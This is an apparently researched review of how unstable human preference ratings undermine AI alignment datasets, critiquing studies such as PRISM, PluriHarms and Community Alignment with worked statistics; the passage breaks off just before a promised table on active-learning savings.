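Some arbitrary variation may be impossible to remove. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) found that across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of respondents changed their answer to a two-option question when asked the identical question again, usually in the same survey. Better wording made no significant difference in four experiments. They argue that much of the instability comes from randomness intrinsic to human beings, rather than from a lack of preferences or a fault in the questions.

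In one of their experiments, respondents learned that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country than Candidate B, and then voted in four races. Picking A every time was the best strategy, yet 45% mixed their votes. Some may have been hedging on purpose rather than answering at random. Still, respondents have little time to reconsider a policy between two questions in one survey, so considered changes of mind can't explain much of the 23%.

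Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. Reasons would help, but people do not always describe their own choices accurately. Participants who finished all five sessions scored how much each feature had influenced them. Those with the most stable answers gave scores that differed most from the weights inferred from their choices, probably because they listed more features than they used.

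### Which answer should a system follow?

Suppose an annotator gives the kidney to the parent with a criminal record on Monday and to the childless patient on Thursday. A system could follow the first answer, the second, some average of them, or neither. Keswani and colleagues think the right choice depends on why the answer changed. Later answers deserve more weight if the annotator was learning what they valued, and less if they were getting tired. If the annotator has no settled view yet, the researchers could keep asking. (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines whether chatbot ratings contain non-attitudes or preferences constructed on the spot.) If the annotator thinks each case through afresh, the system could follow their current preferences and point out the inconsistency.

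Pointing out the inconsistency seems the best default when the person is still available to ask. A doctor using a decision aid can look at both answers and say which one she stands by. The annotators behind a training dataset are usually no longer available, and a developer who has only one answer from each of them won't know about any inconsistency.

Boerstler and colleagues also raise the possibility that the annotator is indifferent. Someone who thinks two patients have equally strong claims can pick A on Monday and B on Thursday without any change in their values. In that case, the system has no right answer to recover, although the outcome still matters to both patients. Letting annotators answer "no preference" would at least show that the decision needs some other basis, such as a lottery.

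How much this instability matters depends on the stakes. Boerstler and colleagues think asking once is enough where 80 to 90% stability will do, as with a choice between a candy bar and a piece of fruit, but not for difficult questions about who gets a kidney.

### What wavering does to a group's share

One might hope that individual reversals cancel out when researchers average over a group. They don't, as a simple model shows. (It is an illustration and not a finding of the kidney studies.) Suppose a share $p$ of a group favours Patient A, and each person reports the opposite of their preference with probability $e$. The share who report A is then

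$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = p(1-2e) + e$$

If 70 people in 100 favour A and $e$ is 0.2, 14 of the 70 report B, and six of the other 30 report A. The researcher counts 56 + 6 = 62 votes for A, so a 70% majority looks like 62%. More people favour A than B, so more answers are reversed from A to B than from B to A. As with a biased sample, adding more people does not correct the error.

Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* for surveys in which people choose between two options with several features each, much like the kidney scenarios. The table applies the formula to three imaginary groups.

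| Group | Share who favour A | Chance of reporting the opposite | Share who report A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 0.05 | 68% |
| Second | 70% | 0.20 | 62% |
| Third | 65% | 0.05 | 63.5% |

The first two groups have identical preferences but seem to differ by six points. With 1,000 annotators in each, the difference would be statistically significant, and a developer might conclude that the groups hold different values. The third group favours A less than the second does but seems to favour it more.

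Instability also makes a group look more divided than it is. If every member favoured A but reported B 20% of the time, two members would give the same answer with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, so they would seem to disagree about a third of the time. Low agreement within a group, as in the chatbot and slur studies, could therefore come partly from individual members giving different answers to the same question at different times.

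Demographic groups differ in how consistently they answer. Clayton and colleagues often found lower consistency among younger, non-white and male respondents, though the pattern varied between studies. When they corrected 4,422 differences between subgroups in eight replicated studies, about 82% grew, 12% shrank and 5% changed direction. In one case, Republicans seemed more opposed than Democrats to admitting migrants who worked as house cleaners, until the correction reversed the difference. Keswani and colleagues do not report stability by demographic group, so it is unclear whether groups also differ in how consistently they make kidney choices.

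The correction needs only a few repeated questions, which can also help researchers decide where to collect more ratings. If people reverse their preference independently each time, two answers from the same person will differ with probability $2e(1-e)$. When 32% of a group change their answer on a repeat, $e$ is 0.2, and the researcher can solve for the true share:

$$p = \frac{0.62 - 0.2}{1 - 2 \times 0.2} = 0.7$$

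By the same calculation, Jenke and King's 23% implies that $e$ is about 0.13.

But the correction assumes that people who favour A are as likely to misreport as people who favour B. Reversals can then shrink a majority but never overturn it, whereas if one side misreports more often, a minority can look like a majority. In one of Boerstler and colleagues' scenarios, annotators chose Patient A 52.9% of the time and had an average stability of 86.4%, and the team warns that it is hard to be certain of A's lead. Suppose that only 48% of people favoured A and that they seldom wavered ($e = 0.05$), while the 52% who favoured B found the choice harder ($e = 0.15$). A would then get about 53% of the votes.

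Using one value of $e$ for a whole survey may also be wrong. Clayton and colleagues found that consistency hardly depended on which options people were comparing, except in extreme and unrealistic cases. In the kidney studies, however, it depended heavily on the scenario. The two findings may be compatible, since the kidney researchers deliberately included some lopsided pairs.

The formula also assumes that everybody has a definite preference, which they sometimes misreport. Suppose instead that nobody in a group has a definite preference, and each member picks Patient A 62% of the time. About 47% of them would change their answer on a repeat, which gives an $e$ of 0.38. The corrected share would then be $(0.62 - 0.38)/(1 - 0.76)$, or 100%. A researcher who trusted this correction would conclude that the whole group favours Patient A, even though each member would give the kidney to Patient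 B 38% of the time.

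## Auditing PRISM and PluriHarms: do the ratings record preferences?

The kidney researchers repeated scenarios to see whether people's answers changed. Most datasets of AI ratings contain no planned repeats, so in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for cases where an annotator had judged the same or very similar things more than once. They argue that developers should find out whether ratings are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. If most of a group's members have no opinion about a scenario, even a perfectly representative sample of their answers can't show what the group values.

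### The two datasets

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues released PRISM in 2024. For this dataset, 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote their own messages to 21 language models and scored the replies from 1 to 100. The opening message of each conversation went to up to four models at once. The annotators also answered a survey about their backgrounds and how they wanted chatbots to behave.

*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) is smaller and more controlled than PRISM. Li and colleagues asked 100 people in the United States to judge the same 150 prompts in one session. Each annotator imagined that a chatbot had given a helpful and accurate response, and scored the potential harm from 0 (a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (a request for ways to traffic children). Li and colleagues also recorded ten demographic attributes, such as education and political affiliation, and 21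 psychological measures, such as empathy and moral priorities.

A language model wrote 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, ranging from innocent to clearly harmful. An algorithm then selected 150 of these prompts, with an emphasis on borderline cases.

The PluriHarms ratings seem to record something about the people who gave them. Annotators' traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, but a person's ratings were more useful for predicting their other ratings. When GPT-4.1 was given 100 of a person's ratings, its predictions of the other 50 were off by about 20 points on average, compared with 25 when it was given only the average ratings of all annotators. But some of this improvement may come from how people use the scale. Someone who scores everything 20 points higher than other people is easier to predict from their own ratings, even if they have no settled view of any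 particular prompt.

### Four kinds of answer

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported on a panel of Americans who had answered the same political questions several times over four years. On some issues, many people's answers changed with no apparent pattern. Converse suggested that some respondents held firm opinions and the rest were in effect choosing at random. Later researchers found that people answer without an opinion to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that survey results can change dramatically when "don't know" is an option.

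Other people do have a preference, but form it while they answer. The psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed the evidence for these constructed preferences in 1995. In an experiment he and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971, people chose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had rejected. People also react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, although the two are equivalent. A constructed preference still shows what a person cares about when a question draws attention to it. An annotator might pick the priest joke about golf if the instructions mention respect and the one about confession if they mention fun. Someone with a non-attitude would pick arbitrarily in both cases.

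Ghafouri and colleagues add two more types of answer and propose a check and a treatment for each.

| Type of answer | What lies behind it | Check | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Repeat the scenario later | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A preference formed on the spot | Reword the scenario without changing its meaning | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
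| Measurement artefact | Confusion, inattention or a faulty question | Change the order of the options; look for illogical scores | Fix the question or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | See whether the answer survives repetition and rewording and fits the person's other answers | Use it for training, with pluralistic methods |

The checks do not separate the types cleanly. People with no opinion often answer a reworded question differently, and so do people with a constructed preference. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical in the data. They therefore also consider whether the content gives people anything to have a preference about, which the researcher has to judge because the ratings do not show it.

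### Similar prompts, different scores

To find near-repeats, Ghafouri and colleagues used a model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, then measured how similar the lists were. A similarity of 1 means that the model does not distinguish between the prompts. They set the threshold at 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, which contains no exact repeats. They counted a similar pair as inconsistent if one person's scores for the two prompts were at least 15 points apart.

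By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. Two scores picked uniformly at random from a 100-point scale would differ by at least 15 points about 72% of the time. So even if every inconsistency were real, the annotators were far from answering at random.

In PRISM, the team matched the prompts but not the replies, which were what the annotators scored. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies. In the other 71, an annotator may have found one reply better than the other, which is what the scores were supposed to show.

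The robustness check makes this problem look worse. At the same similarity threshold of 0.9, it includes 43,933 PRISM pairs instead of 683, and 55% of them are inconsistent. The paper does not explain the difference, but the larger set probably includes many cases where several models replied to one opening message. The paper's claim that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of pairs fits the larger set much better.

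The inconsistency rate barely changes with the similarity threshold. It was 54% for pairs with a similarity of at least 0.6 and 55% for pairs with identical prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues present this as evidence that the rate is robust. But if the rate measured how often people change their minds about the same thing, it should fall as the things they judge become more alike. A nearly constant rate suggests that most of the differences came from something else, such as the quality of the replies.

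The PluriHarms figure has a different problem, which is that it counts as inconsistent some answers that Ghafouri and colleagues classify as consistent in their detailed analysis. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs, one prompt was meant to be more harmful. For example, both prompts in one pair asked how to win the trust of children online, but the children's ages differed. In 106 cases, annotators scored the prompt meant to be more harmful more than 15 points higher. The headline figure includes these cases among its 240 inconsistencies, and without them the rate falls from 36% to 20%.

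The best evidence comes from the three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. Across these pairs, 47 of 281 observations (17%) differed by more than 30 points.

| Request | Average scores for the two wordings | Annotators whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
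| How to override a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

Nearly everyone scored the Goldman Sachs prompts close to zero, which left little room for inconsistency. Without that pair, the rate rises to 23%. A group average can hide individual changes. On the app prompts, more than a fifth of the annotators changed their scores by over 30 points, but the increases and decreases almost cancelled out, so the average moved by only one point.

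The changes did not cancel out for the reactor prompts, where the average rating fell by 15 points and one annotator's rating fell from 100 to 0. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute such changes to wording. They may be right, but one prompt asked how to raise the reactor's reactivity while ignoring alarms, and the other asked for a plan to maximize its power output, which might sound more like a legitimate engineering problem. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, so it would help to know whether other people agreed.

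The 15-point threshold is also a choice. Ghafouri and colleagues found that 37% of pairs were inconsistent at 15 points in a looser set of PluriHarms pairs, with a similarity of at least 0.6. When they instead required a difference of twice the standard deviation of each annotator's own score differences, the rate was 15%. Both thresholds are defensible, so no single percentage from this audit should be read as the share of ratings that are not preferences.

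### The 44 exact repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 of PRISM's 136 inconsistent pairs in which an annotator had scored the same reply by the same model to the same prompt twice. They judged what kind of answer each inconsistency revealed.

| Content | Pairs | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artefact | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings and thanks | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
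| Factual questions | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ethical or political questions | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

In the most striking case, one person gave a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. It is hard to imagine a preference that would produce all three. Another person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference because the reply could seem balanced on one occasion and evasive on another.

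The strong link between content and type of answer, which they treat as support for their classification, results largely from the way they classified the answers. They called an inconsistency a non-attitude when the content seemed to offer no basis for a preference, and greetings seldom offer one.

The table also gives little support to the paper's claim that these failures are common in the value judgements that matter most for alignment. Only four of the 44 pairs concerned ethical or political questions, and Ghafouri and colleagues classified none of them as non-attitudes. A person may have no stable opinion of "Hi there!" and still have a stable opinion of abortion.

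More importantly, we cannot tell from the 44 pairs how often people contradict themselves, because the team selected only pairs whose scores differed by at least 15 points. Calculating a rate would require the number of exact repeats that received similar scores, which the paper does not report. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because three of the pairs come from the same three scores for "Hello". Ghafouri and colleagues themselves recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator to measure one person's consistency.

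Some of these changes may not be inconsistencies. The team matched the exchange but not the conversation before it, although they describe PRISM's scores as holistic ratings of full conversations. A person who gives "You're welcome!" 100 in one conversation and 50 in another may be scoring the advice that came before. Four of the nine PRISM cases that the paper describes also include a score of exactly 50, which might be a considered judgment or might come from annotators who left a slider in the middle.

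### Who disappears with the inconsistent annotators?

The paper's most alarming result is that removing the most inconsistent PluriHarms annotators reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues did not use repeated or reworded prompts. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator $a$ and theme $t$:

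$$\text{Inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings in theme } t}{\text{expected variance of a random set of } a\text{'s ratings}}$$

The random set has as many prompts as the theme. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary about as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

They then simulated small annotation projects by drawing five annotators at a time and calling a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Removing the less consistent half of the annotators before drawing changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts, or 11%. Removing the more consistent half instead changed it on 11 prompts. The 18.6% probably comes from adding the two counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. Even the 11% is hard to interpret without a comparison that removes a random half of the annotators,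 because that would also change some close verdicts.

The paper also states that filtering raises the average harm rating by over 13 points, but that is the gap between the two halves. If the halves are the same size, removing one moves the overall average by half as much, or about 6.6 points.

A deeper problem is that the ratio measures how widely a person's ratings spread within a theme, and they can spread for good reasons. By design, PluriHarms includes milder and more serious requests on similar subjects. An annotator who distinguishes a harmless question about privacy from a dangerous one will have a higher ratio than someone who gives every privacy question 70.

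The upper limit of the scale makes strict annotators look even more consistent. Suppose an annotator scores five prompts about self-harm at 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and five unrelated prompts at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. The ratio for self-harm is about 0.2. A second, stricter annotator would score every prompt 40 points higher, but the scale stops at 100. All five self-harm prompts therefore get 100 and the ratio is zero, which makes the second annotator look perfectly consistent.

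This could help explain why annotators with lower ratios gave higher harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the correlation as evidence that unstable judgements are biased towards leniency. Dividing by each person's baseline corrects for people who bunch all their ratings together, but not for people who reach the ceiling only on harmful themes. The paper reports no test for this ceiling effect. One could repeat the analysis on prompts that almost nobody scored near 0 or 100, or use repeated ratings of the same prompts to check whether lenient people change their answers more often.

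Until someone does, a developer who filters by this ratio risks removing lenient annotators for being lenient. If lenient annotators are more common in one demographic group, the filter will make that group seem stricter than it is. The available evidence, though, suggests that the filter would not remove annotators from any one group much more often than from others. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict the ratio from age, gender, ethnicity, education, income, politics and other traits, and none was significant at the 5% level. The largest demographic coefficient, for women, was 0.044, while the ratio itself was typically somewhat below 1. The model included 97 annotators, so small differences between groups could still exist without being detected.

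Differences between themes accounted for about half of the variation that the traits didn't explain, while lasting differences between annotators accounted for only about a tenth. This weakens the case for removing annotators at all, because someone with a high ratio for economic harm may have a low ratio for violence.

### When groups read "helpful" differently

Even consistent annotators can mislead a developer about what their group values. Suppose a user writes that his father was just diagnosed with diabetes. Reply A explains the treatment, and Reply B is sympathetic. Everyone in two groups agrees that A is more informative, that B is more comforting, and that a good chatbot should offer both information and comfort. But when the developer asks which reply is more helpful, one group picks A because it takes "helpful" to mean informative, and the other picks B because it takes the word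 to mean supportive.

The question lacks measurement invariance because it means different things to the two groups. The developer would mistake a difference in vocabulary for a difference in values. Repeating the question a week later would not reveal the mistake, since each group would interpret "helpful" as before and give the same answer.

Psychologists look for such problems with an analysis of differential item functioning. It tests whether people with the same underlying attitude answer a question differently depending on their group. If $\theta$ is a person's attitude, $g$ is their group and $Y$ is their answer, a question works the same way for everyone when

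$$P(Y \mid \theta, g) = P(Y \mid \theta)$$

Once we know someone's attitude, knowing their group should not help us predict their answer. Researchers cannot observe the attitude $\theta$ directly, so they estimate it from answers to related questions. In the diabetes case, they could ask how much people value qualities such as clear information and emotional support, then compare members of the two groups who have the same scores. If the groups differ only in their attitudes, these matched members should choose Reply B as more helpful at about the same rate in both groups. If 70% chose it in one group and only 40% in the other, the question would probably be working differently in the two groups.

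The test requires related questions that mean the same thing to both groups. If every question contained the word "helpful", the same misunderstanding would affect the matching scores and could hide the problem. The test also needs enough people at each level of $\theta$, which rules out datasets with ten people per group. It can show that a question works differently for the two groups but not why, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they understood it.

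They do not run this test on either dataset. PluriHarms gave its annotators two examples to fix the ends of the scale, but they could still disagree about what makes a request harmful. In PRISM, people from 75 countries scored replies without a shared definition of a good one. A gap between countries' scores could therefore come from differences in people's values, in their understanding of the task, or in how freely they give high scores.

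Repeating questions can also fail to reveal an error that many annotators share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could push many people's ratings in the same direction. For instance, annotators who have spent a week reading violent material might all prefer more soothing replies. Averaging the ratings would not remove this shift, and repeating the questions under the same conditions might not detect it. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but offers no direct evidence that the shift happens in preference data.

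### Defending a choice one did not make

Research on choice blindness gives some reason to doubt that asking annotators to explain their ratings would show whether they hold real preferences. In a 2005 experiment, Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

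Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried this with chatbot replies. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of replies from a public RLHF dataset. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the rejected reply on the next page, labelled it as their choice, and asked them to explain why it was better. They objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. One participant had picked a reply that explained how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. After the swap, the participant praised the other reply for its accuracy, although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

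The explanations are more informative than the 9%. Language models, with some manual checking, classified each explanation by which of the two replies it matched.

| Explanation | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Matched the reply the person had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Matched the swapped reply | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

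In 69 cases, people did not object to the swap but gave reasons that fit their original choice, so they evidently remembered some of what they had liked about it. People clearly defended the reply they had not chosen in only about a fifth of all cases. Some participants may also have noticed a swap and said nothing, since several described the trick afterwards though they had never objected to it.

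Wu takes the results as evidence that preferences form during the task. The results fit that view, but people can fail to notice a swap and still have a preference. Wu did not show participants the same pairs again, so we don't know whether they would have repeated their choices. They may also have missed the swap because they saw only one reply on the explanation page and had no reason to expect deception.

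The swap experiment shows that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of a preference, which makes it harder to settle an inconsistency by asking raters for their reasons afterwards. An explanation written before choosing, or while both replies are still visible, might be more reliable. The 91% of swaps that went undetected does not mean that 91% of ratings are wrong, because participants had already made their choices before the swap, and ordinary annotation platforms do not swap them.

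### Three days later

The direct test is to show people the same comparison again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a small test of this kind, in which people made the same choice 68% of the time. They were comparing replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT themselves, so they had more reason than most annotators to care about the answers. Even when they had first called one reply much better, they preferred it again in only 34 of 46 cases (74%). They repeated slight preferences less often, but with so few comparisons, the difference could easily be due to chance.

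Converse's idea of firm opinions mixed with coin tosses gives a rough sense of what 68% might mean. In the main study, people preferred each kind of reply around 40% of the time and called the two about the same in the rest. Someone who answered at random in those proportions would therefore return to the same side about 40% of the time. If a share $s$ of the judgements were firm and the others were random, then

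$$0.68 = s + (1 - s) \times 0.40$$

which gives $s \approx 0.47$, so slightly under half of the judgements would be firm. But the 68% would look the same if nobody answered at random and every judgement were a moderate preference that had a 68% chance of returning. Under Converse's account, a developer should try to identify the empty judgements and discard them. If all the judgements are moderate preferences, there are no empty ones to discard, and removing the pairs that changed would only make people look more certain than they are. Two answers per comparison cannot tell these possibilities apart.

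## Choosing which scenarios to collect next

Asking the same people to rate the same scenarios twice can show whether a group's members disagree with each other or are individually unsure. A developer should find this out before paying for more ratings.

Suppose two groups of 100 Catholics judge whether a chatbot may tell the joke about confession, and both split 50–50. In the first group, half the members would always say yes and the other half would always say no. In the second, everyone answers at random. With one rating per person, the developer can't tell the groups apart, because both have the same split and the same rate of disagreement between randomly chosen members. Recruiting 10,000 more people for each group would not help, because both would still split evenly. But if the developer asks the same people again a week later, nobody in the first group will change their answer, while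 about half of the second group will.

The firm group contains two camps, and a developer could let users choose between them. The random group contains no camps at all.

### Disagreement between people and variation within a person

Count a yes as 1 and a no as 0. Let $q_i$ be the probability that person $i$ says yes on any one occasion, and let $p$ be the average of these probabilities across the group. The variance of the group's answers then has two parts:

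$$p(1-p) = \operatorname{Var}(q_i) + \operatorname{E}[q_i(1-q_i)]$$

The first part is the variance between people, and the second is the variance within each person. Both groups of Catholics have a total variance of 0.25. In the firm group, every $q_i$ is 0 or 1, so all the variance is between people. In the random group, every $q_i$ is 0.5, so all of it is within each person.

One rating per person gives the developer only the total variance in a group's answers. Asking each person again separates the variance within people from the variance between them. Someone who says yes with probability $q$ gives two different answers with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is twice the variance of their answers. So if a share $d$ of the group change their answer, the average variance within a person is $d/2$. Suppose 60% of a group say yes and 20% change their answer on a repeat. The total variance is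 0.24, of which 0.10 is within people and 0.14 is between them, so about 58% of the variance is lasting disagreement. Two members of this group disagree with each other 48% of the time, compared with 20% for one member's two answers.

The calculation assumes that the second answer does not depend on memory of the first. People who remember what they said may repeat it to seem consistent, which would make them look firmer than they are. The kidney researchers disguised their repeated scenarios for this reason. The formula also counts a considered change of mind as variation within a person, although the new answer may be firm.

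With a fixed number of ratings, asking people to repeat scenarios makes the estimate of the group's share less precise. In the example above, 200 ratings from 200 people would give a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, compared with about 4.4 points if 100 people each answered twice. A developer can reduce this loss by repeating only a few scenarios for each person, since even 100 repeated answers would be enough to estimate a 20% rate of changed answers to within about 8 points.

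### When to stop and when to ask again

Stability (how often a person gives the same answer when a scenario returns) and within-group agreement together suggest what a developer should do next.

| Stability | Agreement within the group | Likely situation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Members share a firm answer | Stop |
| High | Low | Members hold firm but different answers | Look for subgroups |
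| Low | High | Luck in a small sample, or something that moved everyone at once | Recruit more members |
| Low | Low | Members waver | Rewrite the scenario and repeat it |

The table combines results from several studies, but none of them tested it as a procedure. What counts as high or low depends on the stakes, which are greater for a decision about a kidney than for one about a candy bar.

The advice to stop has good support. In the kidney scenarios where nearly everyone agreed, individuals hardly ever changed their answers, so the researchers would have learned very little from further ratings.

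Clusters based on value profiles predicted ratings in DICES-990 better than any single demographic attribute did, which also gives some support for looking for subgroups. A developer should therefore look for subgroups in the ratings themselves as well as splitting the group by age or gender. If a subgroup contains only a few people, the developer will need more members before describing it. The DICES-990 data had no planned repeats, however, so nobody knows how firmly the members of those clusters hold their views.

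Low stability with high agreement should be rare. If people change their answers independently, they cannot disagree with themselves more often than they disagree with other members, because the variance between people cannot be negative. A small sample can produce this combination by chance: five people who answer by tossing a coin will all agree one time in 16. If the agreement persists with more members, something must have changed their answers together. For example, everyone might accept the confession joke on Monday and reject it on Thursday because a scandal about a priest broke on Wednesday. In that case the developer should find out what changed and ask again later.

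The evidence for rewriting scenarios is the weakest. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend it for preferences that people form on the spot, but better wording did not noticeably help in Jenke and King's experiments. A developer could reasonably rewrite a scenario once and, if people still waver, record that the group has no settled answer.

### Options that differ enough to reveal a preference

Stable, unanimous ratings can still hide a disagreement if the candidate replies are too alike. Suppose a user tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all four candidate replies are secular, the ratings cannot show that anyone wanted a religious one.

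Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that this happens often. They gave 21 language models everyday requests, such as for a wedding toast or advice on public speaking, and a GPT-4o judge classified the replies on two dimensions from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and tolerance. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values.

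Developers usually sample candidate replies independently from one or more models. On average, a set of four replies included at least one traditional reply only 15% of the time, and at least one survival reply 30% of the time. A model that wrote a traditional reply on 4% of its attempts would produce about the 15% figure, since $1 - 0.96^4 \approx 0.15$. That model would need 23 independent attempts to have a 60% chance of including one, which is more replies than an annotator can reasonably compare.

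Zhang and colleagues' solution is negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of reply in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They did this by asking a model to write four replies at once that represent diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60%, and the share with a survival reply rose to 53%, although the instructions named neither value.

To test whether this helps a model learn different values, they took the opening prompts from PRISM and made three sets of candidate replies. One contained independent samples from a single Llama model, one kept the original replies from PRISM's 21 models, and one used negatively correlated sampling from a single Llama model. A GPT-4o judge then picked the reply that best expressed a given value, and they trained models on those picks using four methods. The table gives the results for one of these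 methods, supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization, on an 8-billion-parameter model. Each figure is the trained model's win rate against the original model at expressing the value, so 50% means no change.

| Value | One model, independent samples | 21 models, independent samples | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
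| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Replies from 21 models did little better than replies from one, because the models were so alike. Negatively correlated sampling improved nearly every combination of method and value. When the team put ten example replies in the prompt instead of training the 8-billion-parameter model, the model's win rate for survival values was 42.8%, compared with 49.4% for the original PRISM replies.

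The judge in these experiments was a language model, which agreed with hand-made labels about 86% of the time on one dimension and 78% on the other. It also scored the trained models. The experiments therefore show that similar candidates prevent a model from learning a value even when the rater consistently prefers it. They do not show how well the method would learn the preferences of actual people, who are inconsistent and care about much besides these two dimensions.

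### What 15,000 people chose

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed nationally representative samples of 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 prompts from a pool of 60, with four replies to each. For most prompts, two replies leaned towards opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was Llama's default. The team scored each person's choices from 0 to 1 on each dimension. Scores varied widely within every country but differed little between countries. At least for everyday requests, a person's nationality is a poor predictor of which of these values they will want in a reply.

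The spread within countries is harder to interpret, because each score is based on few choices. About 14 of a person's 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions, or roughly seven each if they were evenly divided. The main analysis also left out every choice of the default reply, which Americans picked 61% of the time, leaving them with about three choices per dimension. Someone who picked at random among the other three replies would score exactly in the middle of each dimension only 26% of the time, so more than half of such people would be off-centre on both. Random choices would therefore produce the same pattern the survey found, a single peak around "balanced" with plenty of people in every corner.

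Real differences in values probably also contribute to the spread. One could test whether a person's choices on half of the prompts predict their choices on the rest, or show each person some prompts again. Without such a check, the survey is ambiguous in the same way as the case of the two groups of Catholics.

### Why many people should judge the same prompt

The team used negatively correlated sampling to build the *Community Alignment* dataset in 2025. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. The team told annotators to follow their own opinion and ignore what the company might want. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three deliberately varied replies and one default.

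In PRISM, people wrote their own prompts, so a gap between two countries' ratings could come from what people asked about rather than what they value. *Community Alignment* includes 2,582 prompts that at least ten annotators judged. On these prompts, a researcher can compare people's choices directly and estimate how a population divides. The annotators also wrote their own prompts, which cover a wider range of real uses.

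Ten people are enough to show that a prompt divides opinion but too few to describe a demographic group. Having several people rate the same prompt measures how much they disagree, but not how stable their ratings are.

The annotators also differ from the surveyed public. The team recruited them through a data-labelling company that required some English, even for work in Hindi or Portuguese. Zhang and colleagues warn that the annotators' preferences may not represent people who speak no English or regions where nobody speaks it.

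### Choosing the person as well as the item

Developers can also use active learning, in which they train a model on the ratings they have, use it to choose which items people should rate next, and repeat. The usual version assumes that each item has one correct label, whoever supplies it. When people disagree, the choice of annotator also matters.

Wang and Plank (2023), in *ACTOR*, used a model with a separate final layer for each annotator. They compared several ways of choosing the next ratings, all based on how uncertain the model was:

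- Individual entropy picks the text and annotator for which that annotator's own layer is least certain of the answer.
- Group entropy combines the outputs of all the layers and picks the text on which the combined prediction is least certain.
- Vote variance picks the text on which the layers' predicted answers differ most.

They simulated the process on two existing hate-speech datasets, one with six ratings for each of 1,120 tweets about Brexit and one with at least three ratings for each of 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Group entropy worked fairly well on both. The models came close to their full performance with about 30% of the ratings. With vote variance, for instance, the F1 score for predicting the majority's answer reached 52.3, compared with 55.8 with every rating. But on the Brexit tweets, random selection was slightly better than group entropy for predicting which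 tweets would divide people.

The method in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (van der Meer, Falk and colleagues, 2024) first chooses an item, either at random or because the model is uncertain about it, and then chooses one person to rate it. The paper compares choosing that person at random with three strategies meant to bring in minority views. The first picks the annotator who has most often given the rarest label so far. The second picks the annotator whose previous items were least like the new one. The third picks the annotator whose record of items and labels differs most from everyone else's. None of the strategies uses demographic information.

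The table shows how many ratings each approach saved compared with training on all of them. The ranges cover the different selection strategies.

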